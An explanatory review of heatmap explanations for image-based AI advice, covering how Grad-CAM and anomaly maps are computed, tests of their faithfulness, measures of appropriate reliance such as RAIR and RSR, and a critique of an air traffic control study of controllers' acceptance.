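# Heatmap Explanations and the Acceptance of AI Advice on Difficult Tasks

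## How heatmap explanations work and how acceptance is measured

A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay on an image, meant to show why an AI system gave its advice. A chest X-ray may have a red patch over one lung, next to a suggested diagnosis. A photograph of a machined part may have a yellow streak along the edge where the software has detected a possible crack. Designers add these overlays because most systems that give advice about images are neural networks, which have millions of parameters and produce an answer without giving reasons. Experiments usually compare advice that includes a heatmap with bare advice, which is the recommendation without any explanation.

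Some of those experiments find that people follow advice more readily when it comes with a heatmap. Because AI advice is sometimes wrong, that finding alone doesn't show whether people have become better at recognising good recommendations or only more willing to agree. The two are even harder to tell apart on difficult tasks, meaning tasks on which people often err or must work hard when unaided, because a person who is unsure of the answer has little to check the advice against. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial work, cites several earlier experiments in which people accepted more wrong advice on harder tasks, and a couple in which they accepted more of it when the explanations were more elaborate.

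### Computing a saliency map with Grad-CAM

A saliency map is a heatmap that marks the image regions that most influenced a model's output. The best-known way to compute one is Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Kares, Speith and colleagues reported in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025) that it had been cited about 23,500 times.

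Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, image classifiers built from layers of small filters. Each filter responds to a visual pattern, and sliding it across the picture produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the pattern occurs at each place. Filters in the late layers tend to respond to parts of objects, such as an ear or a wheel. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, because the patterns there are meaningful and the feature maps still preserve their positions, which the layers that follow lose.

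Suppose the network has labelled a photograph "tiger cat". Write $y^c$ for the score of that class, $c$, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map and $A^k_{ij}$ for its value in row $i$, column $j$. The software first computes the gradient of the score with respect to every one of those values, that is, how much the cat score would rise if the value rose a little. It then averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a feature map, which gives that map a single weight:

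$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

A large positive weight means that more of this pattern, anywhere in the picture, would on average push the cat score up. Next the software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the weighted maps together cell by cell, and sets every negative result to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$$

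Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the positive values because negative cells probably belong to other categories in the image, such as a dog beside the cat. When they kept the negative values too, the maps located the object less accurately.

The resulting map is coarse. In the networks used in the original paper, the last feature maps measure 14 by 14 cells, so for an input of 224 by 224 pixels each cell covers a block of 16 by 16. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation, rescales the values, assigns warm colours to high values and cool colours to low ones, and lays the result over the picture. The smooth outline that a user sees therefore comes from the enlargement. Because software usually stretches each map to its own maximum, an uncertain classification can produce as vivid a red as a near-certain one.

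Grad-CAM can calculate a heatmap for any class. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, it returns one map for "cat" and a different one for "dog", which its inventors consider one of its main strengths. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a wrong recommendation comes with a heatmap just as a right one does.

Other methods produce similar-looking images in different ways. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) alters parts of the input, records how the output changes, and marks the segments that influenced it. Guided Backpropagation traces gradients back to the pixels, discarding negative ones along the way, which produces a detailed image that mostly follows edges.

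### Anomaly maps and maps of options

An anomaly heatmap, unlike a saliency map, shows how far each part of an item deviates from a normal one. The system learns from defect-free examples. For a new item, it either reconstructs a defect-free version and subtracts it from the original, or measures how much each small patch differs from its closest match among the normal patches. Large differences get warm colours. Factory inspection systems use these maps.

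Many such systems compute the map first and classify the item as defective if the highest value on the map exceeds a threshold. The map is therefore much closer to the actual computation than a Grad-CAM map, which reconstructs the grounds for a decision after the network has made it. The weakness of these systems is that a deviation is not always a defect, since a harmless reflection can be as unusual as a scratch.

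Maps of good and bad options colour the possible actions, rather than the evidence, according to how the system rates them. A display for air traffic controllers, for example, can show which routes for an aircraft are safe and which would bring it too close to another aircraft. The user sees the recommended option next to the ones the system judged worse.

The differences affect how people can verify the advice, meaning check it against evidence they can see or already know. An anomaly map shows the person where to look for damage. A map of routes shows alternatives that a trained controller may be able to assess. A saliency map marks a location but does not show what the network found there, so the same red patch on an animal's head is compatible with both "wolf" and "husky". Results for one kind of heatmap therefore may not hold for another.

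### Why a plausible map can be unfaithful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drove the model's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires a heatmap to identify every image region that substantially influenced the output, and no other region. The correct map is unknown, so people judge heatmaps by whether they look plausible. But a plausible map may not be faithful. A method that only outlined the most conspicuous object in any picture could put a red patch on a bird, and the patch would look right if the model's label were "bird".

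Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests to address this worry in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the model-randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and recomputed the map after each step. Because this destroys what the network has learned, a map that explains the network should change drastically.

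Randomizing the model's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. It hardly changed those from Guided Backpropagation or from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM together to get a sharper picture. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no model or training, and found them strikingly similar. Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which sums gradients over scaled versions of the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. A person looking at the map would have noticed little change, although the signs of the values, which indicate evidence for or against the class, no longer correlated with the original.

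For the data-randomisation test, the same team shuffled the labels of the training images, so a picture of a truck might be labelled "bird", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit when the network had learned no real relationship between digits and their labels.

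*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises the tests, arguing that the results of model randomisation depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified version of the check on images constructed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. So failing the original test does not rule out a method for every use. Passing also proves little, since the checks are necessary but not sufficient according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods.

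The tests are still in use. *FedXCrop* (2026), for example, ran model randomisation on a crop disease classifier, using 40 images of apple plants. It measured the rank correlation between the original map and the map after randomisation, where 1 means the order of the image regions did not change and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Part of the network randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
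|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Its map kept most of its pattern after the part of the network that identifies the disease had become random. Its strongest point also fell on the diseased spot more often than the other method's did. A grower comparing the two maps would probably have preferred SmoothGrad's, even though it depended less on what the classifier had learned.

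Grad-CAM does well in these tests, but Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that it can highlight parts of an image that the network provably cannot use. They took a standard type of image classifier, removed its final pooling layer, which would have shrunk the last feature maps, and trained it with all connections from the lower part of those maps to the rest of the network fixed at zero. The lowest 54 of 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, therefore could not affect the output. The network still ranked the right class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for the same network with those connections left in place.

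The team then prepared two sets of 100 pictures, each showing one animal in the usable part and another of the same species in the dead zone. A faithful map should leave the dead zone blank, but Grad-CAM put a good deal of colour there. The map's overall magnitude (Euclidean norm) within the dead zone was 22.7% of the whole map's on one set and 21.6% on the other. For EigenCAM, a related method, the figure exceeded 50% on both sets.

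The cause is the averaging step. Suppose a feature map has only two cells, an upper and a lower one, each with activation 1. Raising the upper value would raise the class score, with a gradient of 0.4. The lower cell has no connection to the score, so its gradient is 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.2 and multiplies the entire feature map by that number, which leaves both cells equally bright. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell, gives 0.4 and 0, and it scored exactly zero in the dead-zone experiment. However, its enlarged maps in that experiment were blank over 61% of the image, well beyond the area that the network could not use.

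Other tests delete the highlighted regions, or insert them one by one into a blurred image, and record how fast the network's output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the results depend on patch size, what replaces the patches, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the true class. No single measure is currently enough to establish that a heatmap is faithful.

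Faithfulness scores also don't predict how useful a map is to people. Kares and colleagues showed 166 participants maps from Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation and had them estimate, among other things, how accurate an image classifier was. Guided Backpropagation got the best mathematical scores, but Grad-CAM improved people's abilities most, and ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ between the three. Guided Backpropagation is also the method that failed the randomisation tests of 2018, which I, like other readers, see as a warning about the scores.

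Even a faithful heatmap would show the user only which parts of the input influenced the model. When the advice is wrong, the map shows what led to the error, but the user still has to recognise that it is an error.

### Trust, willingness to use and acceptance

Studies of heatmaps report several human outcomes under similar names. Trust is a person's belief that the system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. For instance, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked participants to rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy". Willingness to use is a person's stated desire to use the system, as reported in a questionnaire. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* measured this as "intended reliance" and explicitly distinguished it from acceptance of individual recommendations, which it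 did not record. Acceptance is the behaviour of following the AI's recommendation in a given case.

The three do not always occur together. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still best. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

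*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (r = .425) between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in that behaviour. Questionnaire results are therefore weak evidence about acceptance, and they do not show whether people accepted the right recommendations.

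Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that their maps help users establish appropriate trust, but they were referring to a choice between systems. Their participants compared two networks that had made identical predictions, and the combined Guided Grad-CAM maps helped untrained people identify the stronger one. That skill is useful, but someone who works with one system all day needs to know when that system is wrong.

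Acceptance has to be measured separately for correct and incorrect advice. Overreliance means accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Calibration means accepting correct advice more often than incorrect advice, and it improves as the gap between the two rates widens. Persuasion is a rise in acceptance regardless of whether the advice is correct.

### One hundred cases

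A single acceptance figure can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows. An AI system gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them and wrong in 20. Because each case has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. The number of correct decisions is therefore the number of right recommendations accepted plus the number of wrong ones rejected.

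Given advice without a heatmap, people accept 68 recommendations, of which 60 are right and 8 are wrong. They reject 12 wrong ones, so they decide 60 + 12 = 72 cases correctly. Three different heatmaps each raise the number of accepted recommendations from 68 to 76.

| Condition | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Gap between the rates | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
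| Bare advice | 60 (75%) | 8 (40%) | 35 points | 72 |
| Heatmap A | 72 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 70 points | 88 |
| Heatmap B | 62 (77.5%) | 14 (70%) | 7.5 points | 68 |
| Heatmap C | 66 (82.5%) | 10 (50%) | 32.5 points | 76 |

With heatmap A, people accept more right advice and less wrong advice, as designers hope, and accuracy rises by 16 points. With heatmap B, six of the eight extra acceptances are of wrong recommendations, and people do worse than with no explanation. Reporting only the share of advice accepted would not show this difference.

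Heatmap C is the misleading case, because a researcher could easily report its rise in accuracy from 72% to 76% as a success. People accept more of both the correct and the incorrect recommendations, and the gap between the two acceptance rates narrows slightly. Accuracy rises because the AI is usually right. Of the eight extra recommendations that people accept, six are correct and two are incorrect, for a net gain of four.

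Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general rule. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the AI and $A$ the share of its recommendations that a person accepts. If the person cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, the expected accuracy of the final decisions is

$$A\,p + (1-A)(1-p) = (1-p) + (2p-1)A$$

If an AI is right more than half the time, $2p-1$ is positive and accuracy rises linearly with acceptance. At $p$ = 80% the slope is 0.6, so eight more acceptances per hundred decisions would add 4.8 correct decisions for someone who follows advice blindly, compared with the 4 that Heatmap C added.

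Two other measures show no improvement with heatmap C, and one of them shows a decline. Schoeffer and colleagues also define a quality score that places the achieved accuracy between the worst (0) and the best (1) possible at a given level of acceptance. It falls from 0.6 with bare advice to 0.5 with heatmap C, while heatmap A reaches 0.8 and heatmap B 0.3. The other measure is d′, a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, the standard account of how people distinguish a signal from noise. It is the distance between the two acceptance rates after conversion to the scale of a normal curve, and it is 0.93 both for bare advice and for heatmap C. By this measure, heatmap C changed only how readily people accepted the advice.

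In the example, someone who accepted every recommendation without looking would be right in 80 cases, more than the users of heatmap C. Only the users of heatmap A do better than the AI alone, which Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity. When the AI is much better than the person, persuading the person to accept its advice can still be worthwhile. But the benefit then comes from the AI's accuracy, and it shrinks or reverses on any batch of cases where the AI does badly.

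*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction in terms of losses. It measures how far people fall short of an ideally rational decision-maker on the same task, then divides that shortfall into the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow it from cases where they shouldn't. A heatmap could reduce either loss without changing the other.

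Real data can look like heatmap C. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in words and measured appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Adding explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong recommendations (p = .387). People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper cautions against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

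### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Separating right advice from wrong advice still doesn't show whether people relied on the AI. Of the 60 right recommendations that people accept in the bare condition, many may match what they already thought, in which case the AI only confirmed their opinion. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each person answer first, then see the advice, then give a final answer. They exclude every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two measures from the rest.

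Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, is the share of a person's initial errors that right advice corrects:

$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{\text{initial errors corrected after right advice}}{\text{all initial errors that met right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is the share of initially right answers that the person keeps against wrong advice:

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all initially right answers that met wrong advice}}$$

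RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and a person who always judged advice correctly would score 1 on each. A low RAIR indicates underreliance on the AI, and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Persuading people to accept more advice, regardless of whether it is correct, raises RAIR and lowers RSR, because they correct more of their own errors but also abandon more right answers.

To illustrate this with the hundred cases, suppose that people first answer correctly in 50 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and in 16 of the 20 where it is wrong, or 66 in total. Suppose too that nobody abandons an answer that the AI confirms. The AI then gives right advice on 30 initial errors and wrong advice on 16 initially right answers. The earlier acceptance counts translate as follows.

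| Condition | RAIR | RSR | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare advice | 10 of 30 (33%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 72 |
| Heatmap A | 22 of 30 (73%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 88 |
| Heatmap B | 12 of 30 (40%) | 6 of 16 (38%) | 68 |
| Heatmap C | 16 of 30 (53%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | 76 |

With heatmap C, people correct six more errors than they do with advice alone, but they also abandon two right answers they would otherwise have kept.

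Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures by asking 200 participants to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One group received only the model's advice. The other also saw the words that had most influenced the model, highlighted by LIME, which is the closest text equivalent of a heatmap. RAIR was 29.6% with advice alone and 38.9% with highlighting, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 71.9% with advice alone and 69.5% with highlighting, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.54). Average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40, so a study that used only the trust questionnaire would have missed the difference in RAIR.

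The researchers are too confident that highlighting did more than increase agreement. They argue that mere agreement would have lowered RSR significantly, but with about a hundred people in each group, the reported statistics are compatible with a fall of about ten points, as large as the gain in RAIR. The study's design provides a better argument. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was right in exactly half of them, and at $p$ = 50% the slope in the formula of Schoeffer and colleagues is zero, so accepting advice indiscriminately does not raise expected accuracy. Participants with highlighting nevertheless improved on their own first answers by 2.5 percentage points, while those who saw only the advice lost 1.6, a significant difference (p = 0.02). Final accuracy, 56.3% against 53.9%, did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment offers modest support for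 the claim that highlighting helps people tell good advice from bad, on a task where they were barely above chance to begin with.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer conflict between the measures, and reporting only one of them would have been misleading. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations based on features alone (99% confidence interval), but lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval).

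The measures require participants to give a first answer before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many workplaces show the advice together with the case, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. An experiment with a first answer may therefore understate how much the same heatmap would sway someone who sees it from the start. Without a first answer, researchers can still report acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, which is enough to distinguish heatmaps A, B and C.

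Experiments differ in how they measure reliance on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Twenty of them collected a first answer. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, 8 reported underreliance, 10 used RAIR and 9 used RSR. This sample makes the field's methods look better than they are, because the reviewers had excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, who have less knowledge to check a heatmap against than the professionals for whom many of these systems are built.

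## Air traffic controllers shown safe and unsafe routes

Air traffic controllers are among the few professionals who have taken part in experiments on heatmaps. They usually have their own idea of what an aircraft should do next and can often judge from a radar display whether a suggested route would work. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, gave controllers AI advice with and without a heatmap. They reported that the heatmap made the controllers more willing to use the system and reduced their mental workload.

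The experiment took place at the École Nationale de l'Aviation Civile in Toulouse, which trains controllers and pilots. Eleven of the 21 participants were experts with an average of 15 years of operational experience. Seven of these were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The remaining ten were students about to leave for their first control centre. All 21 worked on en-route traffic, meaning aircraft at high altitude between airports. They had to resolve conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, by ordering one or more aircraft to turn.

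### From candidate routes to a coloured map

The AI system in this experiment is a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. Each candidate solution is a complete set of routes for the aircraft involved, some changed and some not. The algorithm scores each candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the routes are and how many turns the controller would have to order. It keeps mostly the best candidates, plus some weaker ones so that the search does not narrow too early. It then alters candidates at random (mutation), combines parts of different ones (crossover) and repeats the process. At the end it recommends the best candidate it has found.

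The plain display, which the researchers call BlackBox, shows only this recommendation. If an aircraft has to turn, its original route appears in colour and its new route in white, with labels for the first and second turning points. The display also shows the smallest distance that will separate the aircraft, for example 7.2 nautical miles. This is still more than controllers get from their current system, which shows the conflicting aircraft but no solution.

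The heatmap display adds the routes that the algorithm explored during its search. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, a first report from the same project, describe how they built it. The software blurs every explored route with a Gaussian kernel, which turns a thin line into a soft band, and adds the bands together. In symbols,

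$$D(x) = \sum_i (G_\sigma * T_i)(x)$$

where $T_i$ is the $i$-th route drawn as a line, $G_\sigma$ is the bell-shaped blur, $*$ stands for the blurring operation (convolution), and $D(x)$ is the density at point $x$ on the screen. Routes that keep the aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart form a green zone, and routes that bring them closer form a red one. Each aircraft has its own zones. Where green and red overlap, the aircraft can pass as long as the other one changes its route enough.

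A controller can use the zones to explore why the algorithm did not recommend something else. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm suggests a right turn for flight IBE752, and a controller who prefers a left turn can see that turning left would be unsafe. In another, a controller wondering whether an aircraft could stay on its diverted route for longer can see that this would not cause a conflict with flight FIN2655. The point where green changes to red also shows how long the controller can wait before ordering a turn.

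The map consists of candidates that the algorithm actually evaluated, so it is closer to the real computation than a Grad-CAM map is. However, its colours represent only separation, while the algorithm also considers route length and the number of orders. In one example display, flight AFR3218 can either keep its route or turn left, and the controller cannot tell from the colours that turning left is less efficient.

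The density also depends on where the algorithm searched. A genetic algorithm does much of its search near solutions that already score well, and the designers filtered out less relevant candidates. An area without colour may therefore be barely searched rather than unsafe. If the system has mispredicted an aircraft's path, the recommendation and the green zone around it are both likely to be wrong, so the map would not reveal the error.

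### Four outcomes and their effect sizes

Every participant used both displays, in an order that varied between people. With each display, they solved a practice conflict and then a test conflict. Cartocci and colleagues report four outcomes. Willingness to use combines two questionnaire items, one on wanting to use the tool in the future and one on liking its interface. Perceived effect on work combines four items about speed, accuracy, performance and ease. The other two are indices calculated from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

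The table shows the tests of the difference between the two displays. The last two columns give two measures of each effect's size, recalculated from the sums of squares reported in the paper.

| Outcome | F(1,19) | p | Share of total variance | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use | 4.453 | .048 | .072 | .190 |
| Perceived effect on work | 0.255 | .620 | .003 | .013 |
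| EEG workload | 5.221 | .034 | .016 | .216 |
| EEG approach-withdrawal | 3.696 | .070 | .010 | .163 |

The recalculation is necessary because the paper labels all four of its effect sizes "partial eta squared", but only the one for approach-withdrawal (.163) is. The other three (.072, .003 and .016) are shares of total variance. Partial eta squared is the variation the display accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation within people. For willingness to use, that is 0.240 / (0.240 + 1.024) = .190. Dividing instead by all the variation, including stable differences between people, gives 0.240 / 3.338 = .072.

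On a common scale, the heatmap affected workload more than approach-withdrawal, even though the printed value for approach-withdrawal is ten times as large. The printed value for workload is tiny because people's EEG readings differ greatly to begin with, and about 93% of the variation in the workload index is between people.

The evidence is not strong, despite the larger values. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in willingness would run from just above zero to about twice the observed difference. If the researchers had applied a Bonferroni correction for testing four outcomes, the threshold for significance would have been .0125, and none of the four results would have met it. Cartocci and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

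Questionnaire answers depended more on expertise than on the display. Students were more willing than experts to use the system (p = .002) and expected it to affect their work more (p < .001). The study found no sign that the heatmap affected students and experts differently on any of the four outcomes, but with groups of ten and eleven, it could have detected only a very large difference.

### An earlier report with the opposite result

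The result on willingness conflicts with an earlier report on the same project, which is a more serious problem than its p-value. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, published by Hurter, Degas and colleagues in 2024, describes 21 participants who match those of the later paper in number, age and sex, so they are almost certainly the same people. The questionnaire contained the same two items, which the earlier report calls "acceptability", but the plain display scored significantly higher than the heatmap (p = .033). Experts preferred the plain display (p = .021), and students showed no significant difference.

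The earlier analysis also included a third display, a storyboard that showed the solution as a series of pictures. Leaving it out could change the p-value but not which of the other two displays had the higher average. An F-test does not indicate the direction of a difference, and Cartocci and colleagues do not report the average scores, so their claim that the heatmap increased willingness rests on their text and graphs. They cite the earlier report for details of the interviews but do not explain the reversal.

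The average ratings and the interviews fit the earlier report better. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for "I would like to use this tool in the future" was 3.22 for the plain display and 2.23 for the heatmap. The average ratings for liking the interface were 3.78 and 2.67. These figures probably describe only nine people, since nearly all the averages in the table are multiples of one ninth and the 2022 report covered nine controllers. The interviews covered everyone. All 11 experts preferred the plain display. When the ten students were asked about future use, six chose the plain display, three chose the heatmap and one chose the storyboard.

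Of 21 people, 17 chose the plain display over the heatmap, so it is hard to see how the heatmap could have raised willingness to use the system in both groups. Cartocci and colleagues say the project's datasets are in a public repository, so someone could settle the matter by reanalysing them. Until then, this experiment should not count as evidence that heatmaps make controllers more willing to use AI advice.

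The heatmap did not do better on the other questionnaire measures in the earlier report. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. Understanding also did not differ significantly between the plain display and the heatmap, although the heatmap was meant to explain. Experts rated their understanding of how the system arrived at its advice at 4.0 with the plain display and 3.5 with the heatmap, and students rated theirs at 4.4 and 4.1.

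### What the EEG indices measure

The participants wore a headset with eight electrodes, five over the front of the head and three towards the back. The researchers measured theta waves, which are slow brain rhythms, and alpha waves, which are somewhat faster. Because the frequencies differ between people, the researchers first had each participant rest with closed eyes for a minute and located that person's alpha peak. For someone with a peak at 10 hertz (cycles per second), theta covers 4 to 8 hertz and alpha 8 to 12.

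The workload index is a ratio:

$$\mathrm{WL} = \frac{\text{theta at the front}}{\text{alpha at the back}}$$

When people work harder mentally, theta activity at the front of the brain tends to rise and alpha activity at the back tends to fall, which increases the ratio of theta to alpha. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier research in which similar EEG indices distinguished levels of demand in realistic tasks, including air traffic control. The index can also measure effort while someone is working, without interrupting them.

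The index of mental effort fell when controllers saw the heatmap. The researchers conclude that the map made the advice easier to process, which is possible, but the index would also fall if controllers examined the advice less closely. A controller who sees a green zone around the recommended route and stops checking could produce the same reading as one who checks the route quickly and well. The lower index could therefore mean that the heatmap helped controllers verify the advice or that it encouraged overreliance.

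Other results from the project do not show which of these happened. The questionnaire item closest to workload, on whether the tool would make work easier, was part of the combined measure that showed no difference between the displays (p = .620). In the interviews, most controllers expected to need more time to analyse and double-check advice that came with more explanation, which they thought could increase their workload during operations. The experiment did not put them under that pressure, because they had one conflict to resolve and no other aircraft to manage. According to the 2024 report, participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic, studied the display for up to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they wanted.

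The second index subtracts alpha on the left side of the forehead from alpha on the right:

$$\mathrm{AW} = \text{alpha (front right)} - \text{alpha (front left)}$$

More alpha generally means less activity in the area beneath the electrode, so a high index value indicates that the left side is relatively active. The paper draws on a theory of emotion in which the left prefrontal cortex supports approaching something attractive and the right supports withdrawing from something unpleasant. Researchers have used the index to study reactions to public service announcements and to art.

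Cartocci and colleagues call this index "acceptance". It might measure whether a display appeals to someone, but a controller can like a display and still order a different turn. The difference between the displays was not significant (p = .070).

In the 2024 report, the index tended to be higher among experts for the storyboard than for the plain display (p = .088), yet all of the experts said they preferred the plain display. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index reflects an immediate reaction, whereas the questionnaires and interviews reflect longer thought about using the tool at work. If they are right, the index is a poor predictor of what an experienced controller would do with the advice.

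### What the controllers said in interviews

The experts liked the plain display because it was straightforward, resembled the tools they already used, and let them decide faster. They worried that the coloured zones would clutter the radar screen and hide important information. Students were more positive about the heatmap. They found it visually appealing, and some valued being able to work out their own solution from the zones, for instance to account for bad weather that the algorithm had not considered. This is an example of verification, because these students used knowledge that the system lacked. Students also noted that the heatmap took longer to use in complicated conflicts.

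Experts tended to compare the AI's solution with their own and assume that theirs was better. Some said they would rather spread the inconvenience over several flights than penalise one heavily, whereas the algorithm tended to reroute fewer aircraft. One controller was reluctant to accept any solution but his own, because he might be unable to recover quickly if something went wrong. Students treated the AI's solution as equal to their own, and when the two differed, they said more often than experts that they had begun to doubt themselves.

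The students' openness to doubting themselves could reduce underreliance when the AI is right or increase overreliance when it is wrong. The controllers feared that people who had come to trust such a tool would follow its suggestions without checking them, and would lose vigilance and skill over the years. Two warned that trainees introduced to the tool too early might copy its strategies before developing their own.

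Most participants saw little use for AI solutions in conflicts between two aircraft, where they could easily find an answer themselves. They thought the plain display could help with conflicts involving three or more, but they considered the heatmap and the storyboard less useful in complex situations because these took time to read. They also expected to accept the AI's solutions more readily in complex situations or under heavy workload. If they are right, controllers would accept the AI's advice more readily when they have the least time to check it, with or without a heatmap.

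These are predictions rather than observed behaviour, from people who had only brief training with the tools. Hurter and colleagues point out that experts may have favoured the plain display partly because it was familiar. Even so, the interviews suggest that controllers see a heatmap as a tool for training and planning, when there is time to study it.

### No data on right and wrong advice

Cartocci and colleagues do not report how often participants followed the algorithm's recommendations or whether any were wrong, so calibration is unknown. All three heatmaps in the example of the hundred cases, including the one that made decisions worse, could have produced the same questionnaire scores and EEG readings. The researchers suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they list the lack of data on speed, accuracy and errors among the study's limitations.

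Participants drew their own solution after seeing the AI's, so comparing the drawings with the recommendations would have shown how often people accepted them, but neither paper reports this comparison. The earlier paper does report that, on a yes-or-no question, students agreed with the AI's solution more often than experts when they had the heatmap. Because there was no wrong advice for comparison, this could mean either that the students recognised good solutions or that they were easier to persuade.

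Defining wrong advice is harder in air traffic control than in tasks with a single correct answer, because several solutions to a conflict can be safe. A controller who rejects one safe route for another has not made a mistake. Drawing on this project and a related one, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) noted in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that controllers rejected some valid solutions simply because they did not match their own strategy. A useful experiment would include some recommendations that bring aircraft too close together, or that ignore something the controller can see, and measure how often people reject them.

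Acceptance can be measured with professional controllers. In the related project, a team that included Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli recorded how 34 controllers responded to individual recommendations. The controllers' acceptance depended on how well the advice matched their own style. Cocchioni and colleagues report that the amount of explanation had no overall effect, although its effect varied with how well the advice matched their style.

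It is also unclear how realistic the Toulouse experiment was. Cartocci and colleagues describe the simulator as high-fidelity, while Cocchioni and colleagues call the experiment a low-fidelity simulation. The control room may well have been realistic, but watching a short video and solving one conflict on paper or screen is a small part of a controller's job.

The 2026 paper also does not compare easy conflicts with hard ones, so it cannot show whether a heatmap matters more when the task is difficult. The project's designers did vary difficulty by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic, and three controllers checked the resulting levels. The 2024 report found no significant sign that the display's effect on acceptability depended on difficulty. It also gives average ratings for "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated", again probably from nine people. The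 average was 4.33 on easy conflicts and 3.44 on hard ones, with or without the heatmap.

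## Heatmaps on an easier and a harder visual task

In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) studied the role of task difficulty, which the air traffic study left open. They gave people two image tasks, one much easier than the other, and varied whether a heatmap appeared and how well people could interpret it. They report that on the harder task, merely showing a heatmap lowered trust in the AI, while trust rose with the heatmap's interpretability. The evidence is stronger for the effect of interpretability than for the drop in trust from showing a heatmap.

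### How the heatmaps came to differ

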